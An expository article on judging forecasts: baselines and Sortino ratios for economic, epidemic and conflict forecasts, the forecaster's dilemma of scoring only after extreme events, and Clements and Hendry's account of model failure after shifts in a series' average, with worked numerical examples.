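Suppose one model's returns over four quarters are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and another's are 3, 3, 0 and −4. Both average 0.5, but the first has a Sortino ratio of 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the second has 0.5/2 = 0.25, because its one loss is larger.

Goulet Coulombe applied this to a dozen forecasting methods, including several kinds of machine learning and the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The baseline was an autoregression on four quarters. For GDP growth one quarter ahead in 2007–2019, neural networks had a higher average return than the professionals, but the professionals had a higher Sortino ratio (1.80 against 1.09). The professionals led clearly at two and four quarters ahead. At two quarters, they and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) were the only main competitors with positive average returns.

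Professional forecasters don't always do best. For GDP one quarter ahead, kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth curves to many predictors, had a Sortino ratio of 2.85, well above the professionals' ratio. For unemployment, the professionals had trouble beating the autoregression at short horizons. Two quarters ahead, their squared error was 13% lower than the autoregression's, while that of a hybrid of decision trees and linear relationships was 50% lower. For inflation before the pandemic, a neural network organised around economic concepts such as expectations and spare capacity about matched the professionals on average but had smaller losses, with a Sortino ratio of 2.0 against their 1.2.

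Goulet Coulombe suggests that the professionals avoid severe failures because they use judgement and knowledge of the context. Averaging may also help, because the survey figure is the median of dozens of forecasts and a median discards extreme ones.

Professional forecasters can miss most recessions a year ahead and still have a high Sortino ratio. The ratio measures losses relative to the autoregression, so a forecaster who misses a recession as badly as the autoregression does has a return of zero in that quarter and no penalty. The pre-pandemic test period also contains only one recession.

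### How the rankings changed after 2020

Goulet Coulombe tested the same methods again from 2021 to mid-2024, when inflation rose sharply and then fell, leaving out 2020 so that year's shock would not distort the results. The autoregression did unusually well because it was estimated on data that included the 1970s, when high inflation tended to persist. Almost every other method, including the professionals, did worse one quarter ahead. Only the neural network organised around economic concepts kept a positive average return.

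For housing starts, the ranking changed in the other direction. Before the pandemic, no method meaningfully beat the autoregression. Afterwards, the professionals and one of the tree hybrids had squared errors about 30% lower than the autoregression's, and the professionals had much smaller losses than the hybrid, with a Sortino ratio of 2.13 against 0.95. Each comparison uses about 14 quarters, and Goulet Coulombe calls the results suggestive rather than precise.

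Goulet Coulombe's companion paper, *LGB+* (2026), describes the tree hybrid, which builds its forecast in small steps. At each step it tries a small decision tree and a straight-line relationship with one predictor, and keeps whichever does better on data held back from the fitting. In 2007–2019 its typical error one quarter ahead was 33% below the autoregression's for unemployment and 12% below for industrial production. The straight-line part produced most of the gain, using links such as the one between new claims for unemployment benefit and the unemployment rate.

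After the pandemic, that same part made the forecasts worse for several measures of real activity. After the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022, indicators such as the production of nondurable materials pointed to a recession that never came. The professional forecasters also wrongly predicted a recession that year. Housing did slow after the rate rises, as the method signaled.

Goulet Coulombe also looked at a much wider set of data, from the 2018 M4 competition, with a baseline closer to pure no-change. The competition tested forecasting methods on 100,000 series from many fields, and its baseline repeats the latest value, adjusted for the season. On the 48,000 monthly series, the winner reduced the baseline's error, scaled to each series, by 11.6% on average, but the standard deviation of that gain across series was 71 percentage points. The winner's total gains on the series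 where it beat the baseline were only about one and a half times its total losses on the others.

### Epidemics

The no-change baseline is weaker in epidemics than in a steady economy because infections grow or shrink by a percentage each week. Suppose weekly cases run 1,000, 1,300, 1,690, 1,300, 1,000. While cases rise, no-change is too low every week and the trend baseline is exactly right. At the peak, no-change forecasts 1,690 for the next week, which is 390 too high, while the trend baseline forecasts 2,197, which is 897 too high. Once the decline is under way, the trend baseline is right again and no-change is too high. A forecaster who extends the recent trend can therefore beat no-change during the rise and the decline, but loses to it at the turning point.

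During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from dozens of research groups every week and combined them into an ensemble. Its baseline forecast repeated the latest weekly count, with an uncertainty range based on past changes. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) found that the ensemble gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Two-thirds of the 27 individual models they evaluated beat the baseline.

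Cases are harder to forecast than deaths, which follow reported infections by some weeks. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) examined 9.7 million forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead. They defined the phases of the epidemic by the effective reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Most models beat the no-change baseline overall, and ensembles did best, but the forecasts were generally worst when cases were changing fast in either direction. They were badly overconfident in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed them. Fewer than half of the outcomes in those phases fell inside ranges that should have contained 95% of them.

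The results for influenza were weaker. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, studied forecasts of hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. Only 6 of 23 models beat the no-change baseline in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second. The ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second, but it too performed less well when admissions changed quickly. The first season was mild, which probably made the baseline harder to beat.

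Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, argue that better data would not solve the problem of predicting the peak. They used a standard epidemic model with an added group of people in lockdown. Susceptible people enter lockdown at a rate q per day and leave it at a rate p. While few people have been infected, the share of the population still exposed t days after the lockdown begins is

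s(t) = [p + q·e^(−(p+q)t)] / (p + q)

and infections grow at the rate βs(t) − ρ, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and ρ how fast infected people recover or die. The exposed share settles at p/(p + q). The lockdown brings about a peak only if βp/(p + q) is less than ρ. Otherwise growth slows but continues until immunity builds up.

Epidemics on either side of this threshold look nearly the same at first. With β = 0.4, ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.08, consider two countries where people leave lockdown at 2% and 3.4% a day. After ten days, infections are still growing in both countries and differ by only about 5%. In the first country, infections peak on about day 28. In the second, the lockdown never produces a peak, and by day 60 infections are about five times as high as in the first. Case counts are rarely accurate to 5%, so nobody could reliably use them to tell the two epidemics apart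 on day ten.

Castro and colleagues fitted their model to Spain's 2020 outbreak and also found that a slowdown in new infections wasn't enough to predict when the peak would come or whether the lockdown was strict enough to cause one. The uncertainty remained even with error-free artificial data. They conclude that forecasters can give only probabilities for the different outcomes. Their argument applies to forecasts based only on the course of infections. Direct measurements of how many people stay at home would narrow the range of outcomes, but people also change their behaviour as an epidemic develops, and today's measurements can't account for those later changes.

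### Armed conflict

Most countries are at peace in most months, and wars that have started tend to continue, which favours a no-change forecast. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), a research project, ran a competition in which teams forecast changes, on a logarithmic scale, in the number of deaths from armed conflict in Africa. The targets covered October 2020 to March 2021 and an earlier test period. Vesco, Hegre and colleagues (2022), in *United They Stand*, found that a combination of the entries was more accurate than the average entry.

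Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) report in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* that no entry beat a forecast of zero change on the competition's special score. The score is based on the absolute error, with an added penalty for forecasting a change in the wrong direction. They show that it rewards forecasters for staying close to zero even when they expect a change.

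A simple case shows most of the reason. Suppose a country has a 90% chance of no change and a 10% chance of an escalation of size 3. A forecast of x, between 0 and 3, has an expected absolute error of

0.9x + 0.1(3 − x) = 0.3 + 0.8x

which is smallest at x = 0. The best forecast is "no change" even for someone who knows the risk exactly. With squared error the best forecast is the mean, 0.3. Its expected squared error is 0.81, against 0.90 for no change, so knowing the exact risk gives a skill of only 0.10. The no-change forecast's win therefore says little about whether the teams knew which countries were in danger. For its next competition, in 2023–24, ViEWS asked for the whole range of possible death tolls with probabilities, which lets a forecaster report a small risk of a large escalation.

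A no-change forecast always misses the outbreak of conflict in a peaceful country. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh study these cases in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022). They explain that a country's own history is a good guide to its risk soon after a conflict, because violence often returns, but a poor guide for a country that has been at peace for many years. They summarised more than four million newspaper articles by topic and used the topics, with a random forest, to estimate each country's risk. The news topics added useful information about countries without recent violence. Outbreaks there remained hard to predict because they are so rare, and most warnings about them would be false alarms.

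Mueller and Rauh consider how the forecasts could be used to decide when to try to prevent a war. If prevention costs far less than war, policymakers can accept many false alarms for each outbreak correctly predicted. A forecast can then be worth acting on even if its average score is barely better than the no-change baseline's.

### Why the gains come at different times

In all three fields, forecasters add little while the series is steady and make their largest errors when it changes. They beat a baseline mostly by using information about what is already happening, such as monthly factory orders for GDP or reported infections for COVID-19 deaths. Without such information, as with inflation several quarters ahead, they lose most of their advantage.

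Changes unfold differently in each field. A recession lasts several quarters, so a forecaster who recognises it late can still beat a no-change baseline for the rest of it. While an epidemic is growing, forecasters can easily beat the baseline by following the trend, but the same method leads them to predict further growth after the peak. When war breaks out in a peaceful country, there may have been no earlier sign of it in the data on violence, so any warning has to come from another source.

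## Is it fair to judge forecasters by the turning points they missed?

Six Italian scientists and a government official went on trial in 2011 for failing to warn the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people two years earlier. A court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

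Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give the trial as an example of the common habit of examining forecasts mostly after an extreme event, and then only the forecasts for that event. Studies of missed recessions do something similar when they select the years in which output fell and check what forecasters had predicted for them. Lerch and colleagues show that selecting forecasts this way can make good forecasters look bad and reward anyone who always predicts disaster. The dilemma is that forecasters who expect to be judged this way must choose between an honest forecast and an exaggerated one that will look better.

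### A perfect forecaster who loses

In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, μ, and unpredictable noise. Both are normally distributed around zero, μ with a variance of 1/3 and the noise with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and forecasts it. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run average and always forecasts 0. The extremist knows μ but always adds 2.5 to it. The table gives their mean squared errors over 10,000 outcomes and over the highest 5% (those above 1.64).

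| Forecaster | Forecast | Error, all outcomes | Error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | μ | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | μ + 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all outcomes, but it is the smallest of the three on the highest 5%.

This happens because perfect forecasts vary less than outcomes do. The noise moves the outcomes but not the forecasts:

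variance of outcomes = variance of forecasts + variance of noise

1 = 1/3 + 2/3

An outcome in the highest 5% usually results from a fairly high μ and a lot of upward noise. For an outcome of y, the perfect forecast was y/3 on average. The highest 5% of outcomes average about 2.1, so the perfect forecasts for them average 0.7, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecasts for the same outcomes average 3.2, which is only 1.1 too high. The perfect forecaster predicts a value above 1.64 for only about one in 40 of these outcomes, while the extremist does so for nearly all of them.

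The extremist's advantage depends on how noisy the outcomes are. If noise made up less than about 60% of the variance, the perfect forecaster would have the smaller squared error on the highest 5% too. Lerch and colleagues conclude that the dilemma arises when outcomes are hard to predict, and suggest economic and earthquake forecasts as likely cases.

### Why a forecaster who sees the risk still predicts growth

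Suppose a country's output grows by 3% in a normal year and falls by 3% in a recession, roughly the figures in An and colleagues' study of 153 recessions. A forecaster knows that the risk of recession next year is exactly 15%. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes:

0.85 × 3% + 0.15 × (−3%) = 2.1%

Suppose an economy will shrink 3% if there is a recession and grow 3% otherwise, and the risk of recession is 15%. A forecaster who reports the probability-weighted average will predict 2.1% growth, and this average falls below zero only when the risk passes 50%. If the forecaster covers 100 such countries, about 15 will have a recession, and a researcher who looks for negative forecasts will count every one as a miss. The forecasts for those countries will be 5.1 points too high, although the forecaster made no mistake.

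Exaggeration pays even if the judges don't ignore the quiet years completely. Suppose they use the Brier score but count recession years w times as much as other years. A forecaster who believes the risk is p and states x then has an expected score of

w·p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

which is lowest at

x = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If a forecaster believes the chance of a recession is 15%, and the score weights recessions 10 times as heavily as other periods, the best probability to state is 64%. If the judges count only recessions, it is 100%, whatever the forecaster believes. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that multiplying any proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper, meaning that it can reward forecasters for stating probabilities they don't believe.

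Recessions have no scheduled date, which creates a related problem. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examines forecasts of events that can happen at any time and finds the same basic flaw as in the forecaster's dilemma, which is that some outcomes affect the evaluation more than others. For example, a forecast of a crash within five years can come true next month, but it can't be proved wrong until the five years have passed.

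### When a warning pays

Users who fear a miss more than a false alarm should let that affect the decision to warn, but not the probability. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. With a recession risk of p, staying silent costs pM on average and a warning costs (1 − p)F. A warning is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for a warning is a recession probability of 1/11, or about 9%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so anyone who judges forecasters by whether they thought a recession more likely than not treats both errors as equally bad. The forecaster in the example, who sees a 15% risk, can publish a growth forecast of 2.1% and still warn anyone for whom a miss is more than 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

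Now suppose a forecaster gives recession probabilities for 1,000 country-years, and the probabilities turn out to be exactly right.

| Stated risk | Country-years | Recessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 |

If a miss counts as a loss of 10 units and a false alarm as a loss of 1, never warning gives a total loss of 1,000 units and always warning gives 900. Warning only when the forecast probability of a turning point is 60% gives 720, from 70 misses and 20 false alarms. Warning at 20% or more gives 540, the smallest loss of these rules, although 140 of its 200 warnings are false alarms.

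Because users have different thresholds, Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend a Murphy curve, which shows a forecaster's average loss at every possible threshold. If one forecaster's curve is lower than another's throughout, every user is better off with the forecaster who has the lower curve. The area under the curve is the Brier score, so the Brier score is an average over users with every possible threshold. For a single user whose losses are known, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes proper scores that take those losses into account.

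### The people who called it

The forecaster's dilemma also affects which experts become famous. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters.

*That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) describes the survey study, in which Denrell and Fang used forecasts that about 50 economists gave every six months from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting these outcomes had worse records overall. In a later interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell said that the analyst with the most correct extreme calls,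 six in all, missed the actual values by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, came first in the survey for 2005 after predicting higher inflation than most of his colleagues. He had visited a California company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and concluded that people had money to spend. He had come 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rankings.

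NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports Christina Fang's explanation that people who overreact to signals make extreme forecasts more often, so they make more of the ones that come true. Careful forecasters rarely make them because extreme outcomes are rare. The perfect forecaster and the extremist in the simulation differ in the same way.

The survey covers only three years and about 50 people, and the 41.5% figure is for a single analyst. Overall accuracy also counts every error equally, so a bold forecaster could still be useful to someone who fears misses much more than false alarms. Judging that would require knowing how many of the forecaster's extreme predictions failed.

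Keohane applies the finding to Nouriel Roubini, an economist who in 2006 warned of a housing bust and a deep recession. Roubini later predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, but it ended the year near $80. He also predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it closed the year above 1,115. A critic's list of failures is as selective as an admirer's list of successes, so only a score over all of Roubini's forecasts could settle how good they were.

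Philip Tetlock's study of expert predictions about politics and world events, which Lerch and colleagues summarise, supports the same conclusion on a larger scale. Experts who relied on one big idea tended to make overly extreme predictions and did worse than those who drew on many smaller ones. Experts who received more media attention were also less accurate.

### Grouping by forecast

Evaluators can study turning points without creating the dilemma if they choose cases by something known before the outcome. The simplest choice is the forecast itself. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts the average daily sales of thousands of items. Every item that sold nothing had a forecast above zero, so all of those forecasts were too high, however good the method. Likewise, the forecasts for the best-selling items will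 usually be too low. But if an evaluator takes all the items with a forecast of five, their sales should average five if the method is good.

The 1,000 country-years show the same contrast. The probabilities are exactly right when the years are grouped by forecast, but they look poor when the years are grouped by outcome. This is because the average stated risk before the 100 recessions was only 26%, and the forecaster had put the risk below 50% for 70 of them.

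Halperin and Mazlish grouped real forecasts in this way, using average survey expectations for 89 countries from as far back as 1989. Unusually high forecasts were too high on average, and unusually low ones were too low. If this holds for growth forecasts in particular, economists were too pessimistic on average when they were most pessimistic, although a study of recessions alone would suggest that they were not pessimistic enough.

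### Comparing methods by what was known at the time

A researcher may also want to know whether one forecasting method is better than another in particular conditions. The usual test, by Diebold and Mariano, compares their average losses over the whole period. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed a test of a stricter hypothesis:

E[loss of method A − loss of method B | information at the forecast date] = 0

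Two forecasting methods can be equally good on average even when a forecaster could tell in advance which will do better next time. Suppose an economy is in recession one month in seven, and method A's loss is 6 units smaller than method B's in every recession month and 1 unit larger in every other month. The average difference is zero, so the Diebold-Mariano test should find no difference, but a forecaster who knew the current state would do better by switching between the methods. *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability* (2026) uses simulated data of this kind to check whether tests can detect such differences.

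Giacomini and White's test can detect a difference between forecasting methods without showing which state it occurs in. Bauer and Kazak (2025), in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, therefore test each state separately and report the set of methods statistically indistinguishable from the best in each one. They apply this approach to financial risk models, which regulators require banks to check under stress. They sort the cases by the state observed when the forecast was made.

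Studies that sort cases by the NBER's recession dates, such as Siliverstovs and Wochner's, don't meet this condition. A model that was merely more pessimistic about growth than the baseline would beat it in recessions and lose to it in expansions, which is the pattern they found. Pessimism is a less likely explanation for series such as unemployment, where their factor model was also more accurate than the baseline over all quarters.

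### Scores that emphasise bad outcomes

Threshold-weighted scores allow an evaluator to concentrate on bad outcomes without selecting cases at all. They require the forecaster to give a whole range of possible outcomes with probabilities. For any growth rate z, such a forecast implies a probability F(z) that growth will be z or lower, and this probability has a Brier score of its own. Adding up these scores over all values of z gives the continuous ranked probability score. The threshold-weighted version, which Lerch and colleagues recommend for extremes, includes a weight w(z):

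twCRPS = ∫ w(z) [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

Here y is actual growth, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if growth was z or lower and 0 otherwise. If w(z) is 1 for growth below 0.1% and 0 above it, the score depends only on the probabilities given to weak growth. It includes those probabilities in every quarter, even in booms, so a forecaster who always predicts a slump is penalized for the false alarms.

Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US output growth from 1985 to mid-2011. The table gives their scores for forecasts four quarters ahead, and lower is better. The middle column covers only the quarters in which growth was below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total.

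| Model | All quarters | Weak quarters only | Threshold-weighted, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.359 | 0.870 | 0.068 |
| Autoregression with changing coefficients and volatility | 0.329 | 0.970 | 0.062 |
| Four-variable model | 0.402 | 0.924 | 0.062 |
| Four-variable model with changing coefficients and volatility | 0.420 | 0.978 | 0.080 |

The autoregression with changing coefficients ranked first over all quarters, third when only the weak quarters counted, and joint first with the threshold-weighted score. The results were even stranger when Lerch and colleagues scored only the quarters of high inflation, because all four models then seemed to forecast inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter.

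Weather researchers face the same problem. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) uses the threshold-weighted score to compare an AI weather model with a conventional one on extremes. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a collection of case studies for testing weather models, adds marginal events for heat waves, freezes and severe storms so that a model cannot score well just by over-forecasting.

Weighted scores work badly when the event is very rare. If no recession occurs during the test period, the forecaster who gave recessions the lowest probability gets the best score, even if a higher probability was correct. Lerch and colleagues found in simulations that this effect can favour the worse of two forecasts when the threshold is extreme, and that weighted scores were often no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecast. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) casts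 doubt on whether any proper score is adequate for judging forecasts of extremes. No choice of score can make up for the lack of cases when a turning point happens only once in several decades.

### What remains of the case against economists

An and colleagues' count of 148 misses in 153 recessions doesn't show poor judgement, because a forecaster who judged every risk correctly would also have missed each recession whose risk was below about one half. The average error of 5.85 points in those years doesn't show it either, because a forecaster who knew only that recessions made up 12% of country-years would have predicted growth of about 2.3% every year. That forecast would have been about 5.3 points too high, on average, in recessions.

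Sinclair and colleagues' test of the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts has the same limitation. Even the best possible forecaster would predict too much growth in recession quarters, because nobody can fully predict which quarters the NBER will later date as recessions.

The stronger evidence comes from the probabilities in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, because researchers can score them over good and bad quarters alike. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the panel's Brier score into three parts:

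Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast, 0.177 in this sample. Miscalibration is the penalty for stating probabilities that don't match how often the event happens. Discrimination is the gain from giving higher probabilities to the quarters in which output fell. It was 0.104 at a horizon of one quarter, 0.075 at two and 0.018 at four. Even with their probabilities perfectly corrected in hindsight, the forecasters would have removed 59% of the base-rate forecast's error at one quarter but only 10% at four.

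Economists fail to identify, about a year ahead, the quarters in which output is more likely to fall. This conclusion holds because it doesn't depend on picking out the recessions. It shows that the forecasters lacked useful information, but not that they overlooked any. To show that they did, a critic would need a method that used only the data available at the time and scored better over all quarters.

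Two criticisms of the forecasters themselves are also fair. Economists who publish only a growth forecast leave out the risk of a downturn, which users need to know to decide whether to prepare. Forecasters also revise too little when news arrives. Halperin and Mazlish found this in average forecasts for the next year or less, and their finding covers good years as well as bad ones.

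## Why do statistical models fail after a break?

Statistical models often repeat the same error for years after a break. Lack of information can explain why economists miss a turning point, but not these later errors, because the change is already visible in the data. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a theory of these repeated errors. In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (2008), they define forecast failure as forecasts significantly less accurate than the model's past performance would suggest. Their British examples include high inflation and weak growth in the 1970s, the surge in consumer spending in the mid-1980s, and the recession of the early 1990s, which was deeper than forecast.

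A forecast can be poor without being a failure in this sense. If a series is very erratic, a model's future errors will be large, but its past errors were just as large. Clements and Hendry argue that most flaws in a model do not cause forecast failure. The main exception is an unmodelled shift in the average level of the series.

### A series that returns to its average

A simple series shows why. Suppose that

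y(t) = m + r(y(t−1) − m) + e(t)

Here m is the long-run average, and r, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of any gap from the average that remains one period later. The noise e(t) averages zero and has a variance of 1. If m is 10 and r is 0.5, a value of 12 is followed on average by 11 and then by 10.5.

A forecaster who knows m and r is wrong only by the noise, so the mean squared error is 1. The no-change baseline ignores the pull towards the average, so its error variance is 2/(1 + r), or 1.33.

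Many economic models have this structure, from simple autoregressions to the large systems that central banks use. Clements and Hendry call them equilibrium-correction models, because each forecast closes part of the gap between the latest value and a long-run average. The average may be that of a combination of variables, such as the savings rate.

If the forecaster overlooks r and always forecasts 10, the mean squared error is 1.33, the same as in the past, so the forecasts have not failed. Similarly, omitted variables and imprecise estimates make a model fit past data less well, and its forecasts are then about as bad as the fit.

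Even a change in r does limited harm if the average stays the same. If r rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the forecaster doesn't notice, the errors still average zero and their mean square rises only from 1 to 1.25.

Clements and Hendry showed this with a more extreme simulation of two linked series. They changed all the constants and feedback coefficients by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the noise, but chose the changes so that the two averages stayed the same. The graphs before and after were almost identical. When they instead moved the averages by only three standard deviations, the series changed drastically.

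### When the average shifts

Let m rise by d, and let the forecaster go on using the old value. The error is the new process minus the old forecast:

[m + d + r(y(t−1) − m − d) + e(t)] − [m + r(y(t−1) − m)] = (1 − r)d + e(t)

The term (1 − r)d doesn't depend on time or on the latest value of the series, so the model's average error is the same in every later period.

The no-change forecast has the error

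(1 − r)(m + d − y(t−1)) + e(t)

In the first period after the shift, y(t−1) is still m on average, so the average error is again (1 − r)d. The series then moves towards its new average, and the average error shrinks to r times its previous size each period.

The next table follows the example for a shift from 10 to 13, leaving out the noise.

| Period after the shift | Actual value | Old model's forecast | No-change forecast |
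|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.50 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 12.25 | 10.75 | 11.50 |
| 3 | 12.63 | 11.13 | 12.25 |
| Much later | 13.00 | 11.50 | 13.00 |

Once the series has settled at 13, the old model forecasts a fall to 11.5 in every period, because its forecasts still revert toward 10. Each forecast is therefore 1.5 too low.

With the noise included, the old model's mean squared error rises from 1 to 3.25 after the break and stays there. The no-change forecast's error rises from 1.33 to 3.58 in the first period, then falls to 1.90, then 1.47, and back towards 1.33. Neither method predicts the break. The no-change forecast is slightly worse in the first period and does better afterwards only because it adapts.

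A small change in r can also shift the average. The same series can be written as y(t) = 5 + 0.5y(t−1) + e(t), which has an average of 5/(1 − 0.5), or 10. If r rises to 0.6 and the constant stays at 5, the average becomes 12.5. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) call this an induced shift in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*. It causes the same kind of repeated error as a direct shift.

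### British money after 1984

In 1984 a change in British law led banks to start paying interest on checking accounts. This made it much cheaper to hold M1, a measure of money consisting mainly of cash and checking deposits, and people moved savings into it. Econometricians' model of the demand for M1 had been stable for almost a decade. It related money to income, inflation and the market interest rate, which represented what people lost by holding money instead of other assets.

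Clements and Hendry estimated this model on data up to mid-1985 and forecast the next four years one quarter at a time. The model predicted steady falls in inflation-adjusted M1 during its fastest rise on record, and nearly all the outcomes were outside the model's 95% ranges. As in the table above, the forecasts kept returning to an average that no longer applied.

Rewriting the same model in terms of changes instead of levels, with the same estimates, left no visible bias in its forecasts but made them vary more.

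The theory behind the model was sound, since people did hold more money when holding it cost them less, but the model didn't include the new interest rate on checking accounts. Clements and Hendry conclude that a model's forecasting record doesn't show whether its account of the economy is right. The no-change forecast adapts well to breaks but doesn't help a government predict the effects of a new policy.

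### What it costs to adapt

Rewriting a model in terms of changes is called differencing. It works because a lasting shift in the level of a series affects its changes only once. If the growth rate shifts instead, a forecaster has to difference twice. The simplest model of this kind is the trend baseline.

Intercept correction reaches much the same result from another direction. *Seeing into the Future* describes it as adding a recent forecast error to the model's constant to put the forecast "back on track". If last month's forecast was 1.5 too low, the forecaster adds 1.5 to this month's. In the example series, the corrected forecast is

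y(t−1) + r(y(t−1) − y(t−2))

This formula no longer contains m, so a shift in m can't bias the forecast for more than one period. Differencing the model gives the same forecast.

The last error contains noise as well as the shift, so adding it to the next forecast combines last period's noise with this period's and doubles the error variance from 1 to 2. Averaging the last few errors reduces this increase but slows the response to the shift. With r known, adding the average of the last four errors is the same as estimating the model's constant from only the last four observations, so short estimation windows work the same way.

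The table gives the mean squared error of each method in the example, with r = 0.5, a noise variance of 1 and a shift of 3.

| Method | Before the shift | Period 1 after | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.00 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| No-change | 1.33 | 3.58 | 1.90 | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Old model plus its last error | 2.00 | 4.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Old model plus the average of its last 4 errors | 1.25 | 3.50 | 2.52 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
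| Old model plus the average of its last 20 errors | 1.05 | 3.30 | 3.08 | 2.87 | 1.05 |
| Average of old model and no-change forecasts | 1.08 | 3.33 | 2.35 | 1.96 | 1.65 |

The old model is the most accurate in calm times and in the first period after the shift, but the least accurate from the second period on. Over the first ten periods after the shift, the no-change forecast has a total squared error of 16.3, compared with 32.5 for the old model. This reduction offsets the extra error from using no-change for about 48 calm periods. If breaks of this size come much less often than once per 48 calm periods, and the forecaster would notice and replace the old model after ten periods, no-change has a larger total error than the old model.

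Averaging the two forecasts adds only 0.08 to the error in calm times and halves the long-run error after a shift. But it leaves a permanent bias, because half of the forecast still comes from the old model.

Methods that adapt quickly to a break lose more accuracy after a false alarm than in stable periods. Suppose a reporting mistake makes the latest value 2 too high and the old model's next forecast 1 too high. The no-change forecast is then 2 too high, and the forecast corrected by the last error is 3 too high. A forecaster can't tell from one unusual figure whether it comes from a mistake, a one-off shock or the start of a new regime. *Robust approaches to forecasting* works out the bias and error variance of such methods in each of these cases.

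### Wages and prices in the 1980s

In the earlier *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, Clements and Hendry (1996) tested these remedies on British wages, prices and unemployment. Their model included a long-run relationship between the three variables, towards which wages and prices tended to return. They estimated it on data up to the end of 1979, the year Margaret Thatcher's government took office, and used it to forecast up to early 1993. The new government changed economic policy, and a deep recession followed.

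The model's one-quarter-ahead forecasts of wage growth were 0.8 percentage points too high on average, while wages grew by about 2% a quarter. Removing the terms that pulled wages and prices back to their old relationship cut the average error to 0.4 points. A model of growth rates alone did about as well. The removed terms were statistically significant and had improved the fit to the earlier data.

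They then added intercept corrections to the wage and price equations. The next table shows the typical error for the level of wages, in percent, calculated from the average errors and standard deviations they report.

| Forecast | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with long-run relationship | 1.7 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| Same model plus its last error | 1.2 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
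| Same model plus the average of its last 4 errors | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Growth rates only | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 7.5 |

The corrections worked well at short horizons. At 12 quarters, adding the last error cut the average error from 8.9% to 3.2% but raised the standard deviation from 3.7% to 12.2%, so the forecasts became less accurate overall. The same correction enters every quarter's growth, so any noise in it accumulates. The growth-rate model was the most accurate for wages at eight and 12 quarters, even though it left out a relationship that had held in the past. For the three variables together, the model that was corrected using four errors, with corrections also applied to unemployment, beat the growth-rate model up to ten quarters ahead.

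These results come from one country after one large policy change, and the forecasts cover overlapping periods, so the exact rankings may not carry over to other cases. A Norwegian study that Clements and Hendry describe in their later article also found that the rankings depended on the horizon. It compared the central bank's model with differenced forecasts over 12 quarters, and the bank's model did best while the twice-differenced forecasts did worst. When the researchers split the 12 quarters into three shorter periods and made new forecasts at the start of each, the twice-differenced forecasts did best. With the shorter periods, more of the forecasts began after a break had already happened, and they had less time to accumulate noise.

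### Shorter windows

Many forecasters estimate a model on a rolling window, such as the last ten years, so that old data gradually drop out. In the calculation above, a window of four observations recovers from a shift in four periods but adds 0.25 to the error variance in calm times, while a window of 20 takes 20 periods to recover but adds only 0.05.

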